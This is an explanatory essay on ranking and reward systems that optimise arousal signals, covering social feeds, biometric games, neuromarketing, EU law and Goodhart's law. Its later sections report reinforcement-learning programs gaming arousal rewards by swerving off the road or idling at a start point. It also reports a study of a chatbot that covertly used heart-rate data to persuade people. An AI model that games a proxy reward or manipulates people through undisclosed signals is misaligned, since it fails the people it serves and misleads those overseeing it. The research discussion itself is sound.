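Facebook's formula gave angry reactions five times the weight of likes, and one employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Users who did so were unknowingly helping those posts spread. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality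 news.

Facebook reduced the weights in stages. It cut "angry" to four likes in 2018, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Managers dropped a 2019 proposal to reduce the value of all the reactions, but in 2020 the company cut each reaction to one and a half likes. It eventually set "angry" to zero. Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

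The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a commentary defending the original formula. Rarer reactions do signal more interest than a routine like, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole. This fairly answers the claim that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger, but the formula still raised the posts that drew most of the anger as readily as the ones people loved.

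Facebook's corrections sometimes failed because the scores had grown so large. Staff could halve a bad post's score, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

### Clicks against answers

A serious defence of ranking by behaviour is that people may know what they are doing. Someone angered by an article about bankers' bonuses may be glad to know about them, and may forward the article because she thinks anger is the right response. Economists generally trust choices more than survey answers, because answers may not predict behaviour and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. A user may also say she wants less political fighting because that sounds better than admitting she enjoys it.

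Milli's results partly support this defence, because users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. They also show a drawback of relying on what users say they want. The team picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from a set of about 20. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem.

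Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that many companies already survey users about individual posts, train software to predict the answers and include the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can keep users coming back. But engagement still has the most influence on rankings, because few people fill in surveys and almost everyone scrolls. The usual survey questions also ask what people are interested in or want to be shown, so the answers are closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. For example, a user could truthfully ask for more news about a war that makes her miserable.

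### Changing the order

Milli's study simulated a small reranking experiment by selecting tweets according to users' stated wishes. These tweets left readers feeling happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the tweets chosen by Twitter's own ranking. A real feed would probably achieve a smaller improvement. The same people rated how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it, within the same few minutes, and they were likely to say yes to a tweet that made them smile. A platform would have to predict those answers for posts that nobody had rated.

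Experiments on live feeds suggest that some reranking has little effect on how much people use a platform. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that moved posts full of hostility towards political opponents further down people's Twitter feeds. Users liked and shared as much as before. In a 2023 Facebook experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Time spent on Facebook fell by 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. Users engaged less with like-minded sources in total, but they reacted at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw.

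Removing the ranking altogether seems to reduce use more, since Twitter's own tests found that people spent less time on a feed that showed only the latest tweets. Removing it also helped users less than Milli's results might suggest. In another 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues changed people's ranking algorithms for up to three months and found no significant effect on how much they disliked the other political side. Milli's users reported a change in feeling right after reading each tweet, and that change may fade by the next day.

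None of these experiments could change what people post, because reordering participants' feeds leaves writers competing for everyone else's attention. Writers who see angry tweets succeed may write more of them, and those tweets then appear in the chronological feeds that researchers use for comparison. Upworthy's headline style spread to other publishers in this way, although Upworthy's own click rates fell over the years, perhaps because readers got used to the style.

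## Games and advertisements tuned to measured arousal

Social media companies infer arousal indirectly, from clicks and replies. Some game designers instead measure signals from the player's body and change the game in response. Advertising researchers record many of the same signals to predict which commercials will sell.

### How a biometric game works

Hossan, Tasnim and Eishita (2025), in *Can You Keep Calm?*, describe a simple example, a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird that responds to the player's pulse. The player taps the screen to steer a bird through gaps between moving pillars. The game runs in a loop:

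1. Before play starts, a smartwatch takes five pulse readings and the software averages them. Suppose the average is 72 beats per minute.
2. The software adds 5 and treats any pulse above 77 as a sign of stress.
3. The player hits a pillar, which drags the bird towards the edge of the screen. Her pulse rises to 80.
4. The watch sends the reading through a server to the phone, and the game slows the pillars by 30 per cent.
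5. The watch takes another reading, which now reflects the slower game as well as everything else that affects her pulse, and the cycle continues.

The watch measures only the player's pulse. The designers assumed that a pulse above 77 beats per minute means stress and that a stressed player needs help. The pillars would still have slowed if her pulse had risen because she was about to beat her record.

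### Zombies timed by sweat

*Biofeedback in Gameplay* (Ambinder, 2011), a talk to game developers, described experiments at the game company Valve. The best known used Left 4 Dead 2, a shooting game in which a small team fights off zombies. Software called the AI Director decides when zombies attack, which bosses appear, and where players find weapons and health packs. It tracks the game's intensity with a number that jumps when players get hurt and then decays towards zero. The aim is to alternate intense and calm periods.

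In the ordinary game, the Director estimates the players' arousal from events on the screen. Ambinder's team replaced that estimate with skin conductance readings. The sensor, two metal contacts bandaged to the hand, cost $10 to make, according to PC Gamer's *Watch Valve demonstrate tech to control Portal 2 with your eyes*. MCV's *Mike Ambinder outlines the extraordinary potential of biometric feedback* reports that the Director raised the challenge during lulls. The readings also influenced which type of boss zombie appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game Developers Conference 2011*.

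Players rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that the session was enjoyable, frustrating and challenging. Ambinder reported that players enjoyed the game more when it used measured rather than estimated arousal. The text of his slides doesn't include the number of players or the size of the gain. PC Gamer reported that biofeedback made the game "twice as enjoyable", which on a nine-point scale would mean something like a rise from 4 to 8. An effect that large needs better evidence than a press report of a company's own test.

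The slides also include a table of correlations between players' ratings and seven features of their skin-conductance recordings, such as the number and size of the spikes. For average excitement, no correlation was stronger than 0.10 in either direction. For frustration, the strongest was 0.25, which would explain about 6 per cent of the variation. The table has no row for enjoyment. Ambinder listed "difficult to determine valence" as a drawback of both heart rate and skin conductance.

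Both findings could be true, because a Director that detects when a player has calmed down can time the next attack well even if the reading cannot show whether she liked the last one. Her choice of a zombie game already suggests that she wants some frights. Valve's software also did not try to maximize arousal. Ambinder hoped to find "optimal arousal patterns" and described this as work in progress.

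A second experiment penalized players for becoming aroused. In a modified version of Alien Swarm, a team shooter, players had to kill 100 enemies in 240 seconds. The timer ran faster when their skin conductance rose and returned to normal speed when they relaxed. Ambinder reported a runaway loop in which arousal led to more arousal.

A timer that speeds up as a player's arousal rises can greatly amplify a single fright. Suppose a fright adds 10 points of arousal, and each point speeds up the timer enough to add another 0.8 points a moment later. The additions are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and they sum to 50, five times the original increase. If each point adds 1.1 instead, the additions grow without limit. Ambinder found that a decay factor helped, presumably because it weakened each round of the loop. But he said the algorithm still needed a lot of adjustment, and that the link between players'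 arousal and events in the game was not always clear.

He said the most enjoyable thing his team had tried was letting players see one another's signals. Players were very satisfied to see an opponent's arousal spike, whatever the opponent felt.

### A horror game that punishes tension

Nevermind began as a student project by the designer Erin Reynolds and went on sale in 2015. The player enters the subconscious of trauma patients to recover their lost memories (Reynolds, 2013, *Nevermind*). A chest strap records the player's heartbeats, and the game calculates her heart rate variability. The game becomes harder when it detects arousal and returns to its easier default state when she calms down. In one room, water rises as the player grows more stressed and drains as she relaxes (GamesBeat, *Flying Mollusk’s Nevermind horror game measures how scared you get*). Elsewhere, static covers the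 screen and makes the puzzles harder to see.

Reynolds (2016), in *Finding the Essence of Fear in Nevermind*, acknowledged that heart rate variability (HRV) cannot show whether arousal is pleasant. Because Nevermind looked like a horror game, her team had assumed that an aroused player was afraid, stressed or anxious. They then added software from Affectiva that infers emotions from a webcam image of the face. They expected to set it to detect fear, but the game did not feel the same as it had with the heart monitor.

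The team therefore recorded testers' HRV and facial readings together. High arousal coincided more with signs of anger, disgust and close attention than with signs of fear, and Reynolds concluded that the game was disturbing rather than frightening. Her account, published on Affectiva's own blog, does not give the number of testers, and it compares the sensor readings with each other rather than with what players said they felt. Still, it is unusual for a designer to admit that a signal did not mean what she had assumed.

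Concentration lowers HRV, as Mendes notes, which is a particular problem for a game full of puzzles. A calm player who was thinking hard could have triggered the static, which would then have forced her to concentrate harder, in a runaway loop much like the one in Alien Swarm.

Reynolds described the benefit to players as self-knowledge more than fun. She told MIT Technology Review (*Keep Calm and Play On*, 2015) that players came to notice, for example, that the game responded when their shoulders were tense. *Designing and Utilizing Biofeedback Games for Emotion Regulation* (Lobel, Gotsis and colleagues, 2016) presents Nevermind as a way to practise calming down. It describes a study of 47 players and discusses which bodily measures might connect behaviour in such games with behaviour in real life. Learning to calm down is a reasonable goal, but a player can get better at it without enjoying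 the game more.

The four games so far use similar signals in different ways:

| Game | Signal | Response of the game | How the designers treated arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 4 Dead 2, modified | skin conductance | more challenge during lulls | as something to supply in waves |
| Alien Swarm, modified | skin conductance | faster timer when arousal rises | as a handicap |
| Nevermind | HRV | harder when arousal rises | as fear to bring under control |
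| Flappy Bird copy | heart rate | slower pillars when pulse rises | as stress to relieve |

The same excited player would face more obstacles in Nevermind and fewer in the Flappy Bird copy.

### Do players enjoy these games more?

Many games adjust their difficulty without sensors, by giving a struggling player fewer enemies or more ammunition. To justify the extra equipment, a game that uses biometric sensors would have to be more enjoyable than one that adjusts to the player's score. Few experiments have made that comparison.

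For *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame* (2021), Darzi, McCrea and Novak had 50 students play a version of Pong for 18 minutes by tilting a device with one arm. The game paused every two minutes, when the ball speed and paddle size could change. Each group of ten had a different method for choosing the changes. In one group, the players chose. In the others, the computer chose at random, from the score, from the score and a personality questionnaire, or from the score, the questionnaire and seven bodily signals, including heart activity, skin conductance, pupil size and brain waves.

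The version with bodily signals came closest to the changes that players said they wanted. But the five groups did not differ significantly in motivation or in flow, which is absorption in a task that suits one's skill. With ten players per group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations between two methods, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Across the four automatic methods, players whose ball speed changed as they wished tended to enjoy the game more (a correlation of 0.38) but also to feel more pressure (0.43).

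Some evidence does favor tuning games to bodily signals. In a 2009 experiment by Liu and colleagues, a game became easier when heart rate and skin conductance suggested that the player was anxious, and players had a better experience than when the game adjusted to their performance. Darzi and colleagues also cite an exercise game that was more engaging when it used bodily signals, but they concluded that their own results did not support adding the sensors.

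*Evaluating Player Stress and Motivation Through Biofeedback-Controlled Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2025) reports a test of 40 people playing Code: Terror, a survival-horror game in which players search a mansion full of zombies. A smartwatch recorded heart rate and voice level, and as stress rose, the character's hands shook more, the screen darkened and the zombies moved faster. Twenty people played this adaptive version, while the other 20 played a version with fixed difficulty, took a ten-minute break and then played the adaptive one.

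The table converts the published totals into averages per question, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Fixed difficulty | Adaptive, first group | Adaptive, second group's replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest and enjoyment | 4.96 | 5.75 | 5.89 |
| Pressure and tension | 5.39 | 6.14 | 6.19 |

Enjoyment and tension rose together, as they often do in a haunted house. The fixed version kept the adjustable settings at their minimum, so the adaptive version was also harder and had more dramatic effects. Players may have liked the shaking hands and loud heartbeat whether or not their own pulse controlled them. The second group always played the adaptive version last, when they knew the mansion, and 13 of them finished it, compared with 8 the first time. A fairer control would record the changes that one player's body caused and replay them for another player, so that both played the same game but only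 one controlled it. The paper recommends placebo-controlled experiments.

Half of the watch's stress score was an estimate of heart-rate variability (HRV) from the last ten heart-rate readings, which covered about one second. At 90 beats per minute, the heart beats once or twice in that time, and comparing two successive intervals takes three beats, so that half of the score cannot have measured HRV properly. Players still enjoyed the game, which makes it more likely that the extra difficulty and effects caused the benefit.

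The Flappy Bird experiment by Hossan and colleagues has a similar flaw. Twenty-five people played a basic level, a level that slowed down when their pulse rose, and a third level that added a target of 30 points. Positive and negative feelings differed significantly between the levels, but immersion, curiosity and sense of mastery did not. Players found the adaptive levels easier to control. But the basic level showed no score, so players may have preferred the others because they could see how well they were doing. The PANAS questionnaire used to measure positive feeling also does not ask about calm. Hossan and colleagues present the game as a way to reduce stress, but the rise in pulse did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.067).

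Players do not always want an easier or calmer game. *Effects of task difficulty and music expertise in virtual reality* (2025) describes a rhythm game in which players slash at cubes in time to music. Of 32 players, 18 enjoyed the hard level most, 10 the normal level and 4 the easy one. Some who chose the hard level said they liked having to concentrate. Skin conductance barely distinguished the levels. Its measures taken together did not differ significantly between them. The number of sweat responses did differ overall, but not between the normal level and either of the others. A game could not have used sweat to identify the level a player preferred, which the study found by asking a single question.

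In their review *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation* (2025, revised June 2026), Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca found 23 studies from 2015 to 2025 that tested a complete affect-driven adaptation loop on human players. Most of the games relied on in-game data, such as players' actions and performance. Designers often used information about players' feelings to adjust difficulty, but rarely aimed to produce a particular feeling. The search covered only papers that mentioned horror, stress or anxiety along with automatically generated content, so it missed many adaptive games. Still, the pattern helps explain why there is so little evidence on enjoyment. Valve's comparison of measured and estimated arousal remains one of the most direct tests of the question, but it is also one of the least documented.

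### What advertisers want from the signal

Companies that sell "neuromarketing" measure responses to advertisements with sensors as well as questions. They record heart rate, skin conductance and facial expressions, and track where viewers look. Some also use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Companies often combine the readings into a score with a name such as "engagement". If a company keeps its formula secret, outsiders cannot check whether a high score predicts sales, and praise from clients on the company's website does not show that it does.

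Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known independent test, reported in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*. They compared six ways of measuring people's responses to 30-second television commercials: questionnaires, tests of unspoken associations, eye tracking, bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, EEG, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. They then compared the results with the commercials' effect on sales.

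The researchers measured success by advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1 per cent change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, for example, 10 per cent more advertising would raise sales by about 1 per cent. Of the methods they added to the questionnaires, fMRI explained the most additional variation in elasticity. The strongest single predictor was activity in the ventral striatum, which near-misses on slot machines also activate.

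The study therefore supports brain scanning much more than the cheap sensors in a watch or a mouse. The location also fits a signal of wanting, but does not prove that the signal reflects wanting. In another 2015 experiment, Maarten Boksem and Ale Smidts recorded EEG while people watched film trailers. One brain rhythm was related to the viewer's own preferences, and a different one to how much the film earned across the population. So predicting what a viewer prefers and what sells may require different measures, even from the same recording.

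Later reviews are cautiously positive about prediction from brain activity. Brian Knutson and Alexander Genevsky (2018), in *Neuroforecasting Aggregate Choice*, concluded that brain activity in a small group can sometimes forecast a whole market's choices better than the group's own choices do. A 2022 review of EEG studies by Adam Byrne and colleagues found some promising signals of preference but mixed results for every measure.

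None of these results has to involve enjoyment. An advertiser wants people to notice a product, remember it and buy it. A commercial that frightens viewers with a burglary may sell alarms well, and a measure of attention or wanting could predict those sales accurately. The sales figures would not support a company's claim that the measure shows how much people enjoyed the advertisement or the product.

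### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. These data cover physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics, so a pulse can qualify as well as a face. The preamble lists happiness, anger, excitement and amusement among the emotions covered, and excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness.

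The preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so the Flappy Bird copy, with its fixed threshold of 5 beats, would probably fall outside the Act. The Act would probably cover a game that used trained software to infer fear from a webcam. A firm that reports only "arousal" might argue that it infers no emotion, but that argument would be harder to make if the firm called the same number "excitement".

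Three sets of rules apply to systems that fit the definition, and they start at different times:

| Rule | Where it applies | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | workplaces and education | in force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is operating on them | other permitted uses, with an exception for criminal investigations | in force since 2 August 2026 |
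| Duties for high-risk systems, such as testing, documentation and human oversight | emotion recognition that the Act permits | postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The postponement is part of a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban would already cover an employer who used AI to judge from wristbands how much staff enjoyed their work. It does not cover a commercial game or a test of advertisements on paid volunteers, although a company running such a test must tell the volunteers about the system. Who must inform a player when the software runs on her own computer is less clear, because the duty applies to whoever uses the system professionally, and she is playing for fun.

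Lawmakers gave limited reliability and lack of specificity among their reasons for concern about emotion recognition, and Mendes describes the same weaknesses in bodily signals. But the notice only has to state that the system is operating. A volunteer who watches a commercial with electrodes on her fingers may learn that the company is inferring her emotions, but not that her sweat cannot show whether she liked the commercial.

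## What a system that maximises an arousal signal would choose

Valve used skin conductance to time its zombies, and its designers looked for a pattern of arousal that players liked. A cruder system would choose whatever raised the signal most. The argument that such a system would end up favouring stress or craving over enjoyment has four premises:

1. The signal rises with arousal, whether the arousal is pleasant or unpleasant.
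2. In ordinary life the signal may still correlate with enjoyment, so it looks like a reasonable thing to maximise.
3. An optimizer can reach options that ordinary life seldom offers.
4. Among those options, some that cause wanting or stress raise the signal more cheaply than enjoyment does.

If all four hold, a system that searches widely for the highest reading will tend to find something that stresses people or leaves them wanting more, and will keep offering it.

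### An app that plans the day

Suppose an app chooses a woman's activities based on readings from a sensor on her wrist. In this invented example, pleasantness runs from −3 to 3 and the sensor signal from 0 to 10.

| Activity | Pleasantness | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Dull queue | 0 | 1 |
| Walk | 2 | 2 |
| Lunch with a friend | 2 | 4 |
| Football match | 3 | 6 |
| Near-miss game | −1 | 8 |
| Online quarrel | −2 | 9 |
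| Threat | −3 | 10 |

Across the first four activities, which make up an ordinary day, pleasantness and the signal have a correlation of +0.87. An app that maximised the signal would choose the match, which she enjoys most, so a company that tested it only on ordinary days would think it worked. When the last three activities are included, the correlation becomes −0.67 and the app chooses the threat, which she likes least.

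This can happen even when the correlation is positive. Suppose she has 30 ordinary days, and the near-miss game, the quarrel and the threat each happen once during that month. The correlation over the whole month is +0.48, but the app would still choose the threat because it has the highest reading.

An app that treated arousal as stress and minimised the signal would choose the queue from either list. It would never frighten her, but the queue is the least enjoyable part of an ordinary day.

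### Testing the premises

Premise 1, that both pleasant and unpleasant arousal raise the signal, is well supported for skin conductance and for pupil size in steady light. In the picture experiment by Bradley's team, arousing photographs raised both measures equally, whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. The best objection is that heart rate slowed slightly more for unpleasant pictures, so an app that chose photographs by heart rate would avoid them. But the difference was tiny, and the participants were sitting still, not quarrelling or running away. The premise also fails for heart rate variability (HRV), which usually falls with arousal, so a system that maximised HRV would favour slow breathing and cold water on the face.

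The evidence for premise 2, the everyday link between arousal and enjoyment, is weaker. It comes mainly from Russell's students and the Dutch students who wore wristbands. Both groups tended to feel better when they were more aroused, but these links are much smaller than the +0.87 in the example, which also leaves out quiet pleasures such as an evening on the sofa. However, the argument uses premise 2 only to explain why someone would adopt the signal and why early tests might look encouraging. With no everyday link at all, the system would do badly from the first day, and its makers would be more likely to notice.

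The strongest objection to premise 3 is that a wide search need not end badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is everything else that affects the measure. Suppose M is the signal, G is enjoyment, and G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread. On average, half of any high reading then comes from enjoyment, so an option with a reading of 4 would have an expected enjoyment of 2, and one with a reading of 10 would have 5. A system that searched harder would find options that people enjoyed more on average, though only half as much as the readings suggested.

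The result changes if ξ produces extreme values much more often than G does. Very high readings then come mostly from ξ, and the paper shows that the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest readings. So maximising the signal leads to bad choices only if unpleasant or neutral events cause most of the body's strongest responses. Cacioppo's meta-analysis suggests that unpleasant ones might, although it included only one pleasant emotion. The range of options matters too. A music app can offer only songs, and even the worst song is not threatening, while a social feed can choose from hundreds of millions of new posts a day.

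Premise 4, about cost, rests on examples, not a comparison of prices. A near-miss costs a casino nothing, while a win costs it the payout. The sight of a cigarette can raise a smoker's arousal before anyone gives her one, and a threatening message costs almost nothing to send. But exertion and caffeine also cost little or nothing, and *Affective Agent* (2026), a design for a wearable assistant, lists both as possible reasons for a raised heart rate. An app that maximised heart rate might therefore tell people to run upstairs.

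*At the Speed of the Heart* (2025) tested a virtual-reality cycling game in which a computer-controlled character adapted to the rider's heart rate. Riders' hearts beat faster with this character than without it, but their motivation did not change significantly (p = 0.13). However, motivation fell when riders moved from the adaptive character to one that behaved at random, so the adaptation may have had some value to them.

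Wanting and stress may also raise the signal less with repetition, as drug cues did for O'Brien's cocaine users, and people will delete an app that threatens them. These objections weaken the prediction that a maximiser would settle on stress or craving, but they give no reason to expect it to settle on enjoyment, because the activity with the highest reading, such as climbing stairs, need not be enjoyable.

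### Goodhart's law and its forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. Goodhart's law now commonly refers to the ways a measure fails when someone optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

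Regressional failure happens because an imperfect measure always reflects something besides the goal, so choosing high readings also selects for that other thing. In the example, the woman likes the walk and the lunch equally, but the signal is two points higher at lunch. An app that replaced her walks with lunches would record an improvement that she did not feel. This failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild, because high readings still go with better outcomes than average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this kind of failure hardly resembles what Goodhart had in mind, and that a definition wide enough to include it would be very broad.

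Extremal failure does most of the damage in the example. It happens when an extreme reading takes the system into situations where the old relationship no longer holds. A straight line fitted to the four ordinary activities gives:

pleasantness = 0.15 + 0.49 × signal

For the threat, which has a signal of 10, the line predicts a pleasantness of about 5, above the top of the scale, but the true figure is −3. Up to a signal of 6, pleasantness never falls as the signal rises, while from 8 upwards it drops by one point for every extra point of signal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from model insufficiency, in which the relationship is the same everywhere but people have learned too simple a version of it. The data from the four ordinary activities show no sign of the drop, so better statistical methods would not have revealed it. The company would have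 had to measure how people feel during near-misses, quarrels and threats.

In causal failure, an action changes the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which makes the scores useless as a sign of learning. The app would do something similar if it could act on the woman's body directly, by telling her to sprint upstairs or drink a double espresso. If it only chooses among the seven activities, causal failure does not occur. A related problem can arise in training chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers may tend to be long, so a system that selects for length would get longer answers that are no better.

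Adversarial failure requires another party with different goals. The example has no such party, but a real market would have many. If game studios learned that the app recommended whatever made people sweat, they would have a reason to build games with more near-misses, much as writers may post angrier tweets when a feed favours angry ones. Manheim and Garrabrant connect one form of adversarial failure to a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

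### Programs that learned from arousal

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Some researchers have built rewards from bodily signals or from people's reports of arousal. They usually train the program on predicted responses, because training takes far more attempts than a volunteer could sit through.

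McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a signal of this kind to teach a simulated car to drive. They recorded the pulse in the fingers of four people who each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes. When a person is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers and each pulse wave becomes smaller. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view, and predicted smaller waves near walls and in tight turns. The researchers then combined this prediction with a reward for the driving task:

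reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, with a large penalty for crashing. Because the pulse wave shrinks under stress, the second term rewarded the car for avoiding situations that would have stressed a driver. A mixture with λ around 0.25 worked best. The car learned faster than it did from the task reward alone, and did better than a car whose second term was its distance from the wall. When λ was very low, however, the car learned to make "minimal movements while staying safe", which is the kind of inactivity an app that minimises the signal would choose.

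Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues (2022) at the University of Malta ran the opposite experiment. In *Play with Emotion*, they trained programs to play a rally-driving game called Solid Rally. Human players had marked how aroused they felt throughout their races. At each moment of play, the software found the five most similar moments in those races and averaged the players' arousal ratings for them, on a scale from 0 to 1. One program was trained to maximise its score, another to maximise this arousal figure, and a third to match the average arousal of 27 expert players.

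| What the program aimed for | Score out of 16 | Average arousal | Time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 12.33 | 0.39 | 34% |
| Highest arousal | 3.00 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Same arousal as experts | 11.00 | 0.50 | 32% |

The program that maximised arousal swerved even when it was on a good line, and it did not finish the first lap. The researchers suspect that players had marked their own mistakes as arousing because the mistakes were frustrating, so the program reproduced them.

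This result is the closest match to the predicted failure, and it suggests that the ease of reaching a source of arousal might matter. Players had marked two parts of the race as more arousing than the rest, driving off the road and flying through a loop, and the correlations with arousal were almost the same (0.38 and 0.39). A car can leave the road at many places but fly through the loop at only one, which may be why the program spent so much of its time on the grass. The players rated only their arousal, so we don't know how unpleasant those moments were. The result also comes from only three runs of one game.

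In a later test, *Affectively Framework* (Barthet, Gallotta and colleagues, 2024), the same group used a different learning method to train programs to play Solid Rally, a platform game called Pirates and a shooting game called Heist. The scores and arousal figures in the table both run from 0 to 1. A higher arousal figure means that human players' arousal rose more often in similar situations. The "mixed" program gave equal weight to arousal and to playing well.

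| Game | Humans: score | Humans: arousal | Arousal only: score | Arousal only: arousal | Mixed: score | Mixed: arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Heist | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Solid Rally | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The programs that maximised arousal scored zero in all 30 test runs of each game. They quickly found a spot near the start where human arousal had risen, and stayed there. People pass through the start of Pirates in a few seconds, and their arousal rises as they do. A person who stood there for two minutes would probably be bored, but the software had no recordings of anyone doing that, so it kept predicting rising arousal. This failure differs from the one in premise 4 and is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A maximiser can exploit errors in the arousal measure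 as well as choose unpleasant events that truly arouse people.

The researchers justified the mixed reward by assuming that people play to win and "to enjoy themselves (via an increased arousal state)". They could not test this assumption because no person played alongside the programs. The driving experiments have the same limitation. They show that maximising or minimising arousal can ruin a program's task, but not that it can push a person into craving or distress.

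### When the argument weakens

The argument is weaker when the context makes clear what arousal means. Near a wall in McDuff and Kapoor's maze, a shrinking pulse wave is more likely to be a sign of danger than of delight, and in exercise a faster pulse is often the aim. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a robotic wheelchair that learns how hard its user should work. Before training, the researchers measure each user's heart-rate range, set boundaries between moderate and extreme effort, and use them to shape the reward. The wheelchair does not need to detect whether the user is having fun, because it is meant to control effort.

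Being free to leave also limits the harm, since people can walk away from a system that frightens them. Visitors stay in a haunted house because they chose the fright and can leave. But this freedom protects people less when a system makes them want to continue than when it stresses them. In several experiments, gamblers disliked near misses but still wanted to keep playing, especially when the symbol stopped just short of the payline.

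People also need to know about a system before they can avoid it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets talk to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before the volunteers knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the data and 2.33 without. Across all conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position 53 per cent of the time with the data and 26 per cent without.

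After the researchers told them, the gap in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, but this part always came second, so tiredness or familiarity may explain the change. The extra instructions alone may also have made the chatbot more persuasive. A comparison with made-up heart rates would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the data. The chatbot did not learn to maximise any signal, so the experiment does not test the four premises. It does show that a system can use someone's arousal for a purpose they have not chosen, while they have no reason to leave.

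Mild optimisation also helps by keeping the system away from extreme options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that typical choices avoid extremal failure, while "optimizing too hard" leads to untypical ones. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that regressional and extremal failures are mistakes that people should be able to avoid. If the app in the example aimed for a signal between 4 and 6, it would choose the lunch or the match, not the threat.

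Several game researchers have used such targets. The program that copied expert drivers' arousal stayed on the road about as much as the one that maximised its score. In *Go-Blend behavior and affect* (2021), which used a simpler running game, adding a reward for human-like arousal reduced the score only slightly. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (2024) describes software that builds racetracks to produce a chosen pattern of rising and falling arousal. A target range reduces the harm, but a signal within it does not show enjoyment, since a visit to the dentist might also produce a signal of 5. Adding another goal does not always prevent extreme behaviour either. In Pirates, a program whose goal was weighted half towards playing well still stood near the start and scored nothing.

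The most direct remedy is to measure pleasantness as well. Suppose the app ranked activities by signal + k × pleasantness, where pleasantness is her own rating and k is its weight. The match would score 6 + 3k and the threat 10 − 3k, so the app would still choose the threat, despite having her ratings, unless k was at least two-thirds.

A system can also drop the arousal signal and use ratings alone. In *MindPilot* (2026), software chose or generated images for ten people, who rated each one from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). The software used those ratings to select the next images, and their average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The project also worked with brain recordings, but relied on the ratings for this task.

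Unlike arousal, some bodily signals indicate a person's judgement. When a person notices that something has gone wrong, her brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) reports that robots trained with this signal performed about as well as robots trained with detailed hand-written rewards. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used recordings from 12 people and found that learning was faster with nearly all of them, even when the software read a person's signals only moderately well. But error-related potentials cannot show pleasure, because someone watching a robot do a dull job perfectly would produce few of them and might not enjoy it.

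Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, combined arousal with a measure that responds to pleasantness. Their robot plays draughts, and its reward for each step is:

reward = ⅓ × [game score + 2 × face × (1 − e^(−n))]

Here n is the number of brief sweat responses, and the face term is +1 for a happy expression and −1 for an angry one. Sweating raises the reward when the player smiles and lowers it when she scowls, which deals with the main problem in the worked example. The game score is +1 when the player is losing and −1 when she is winning, to keep the game challenging.

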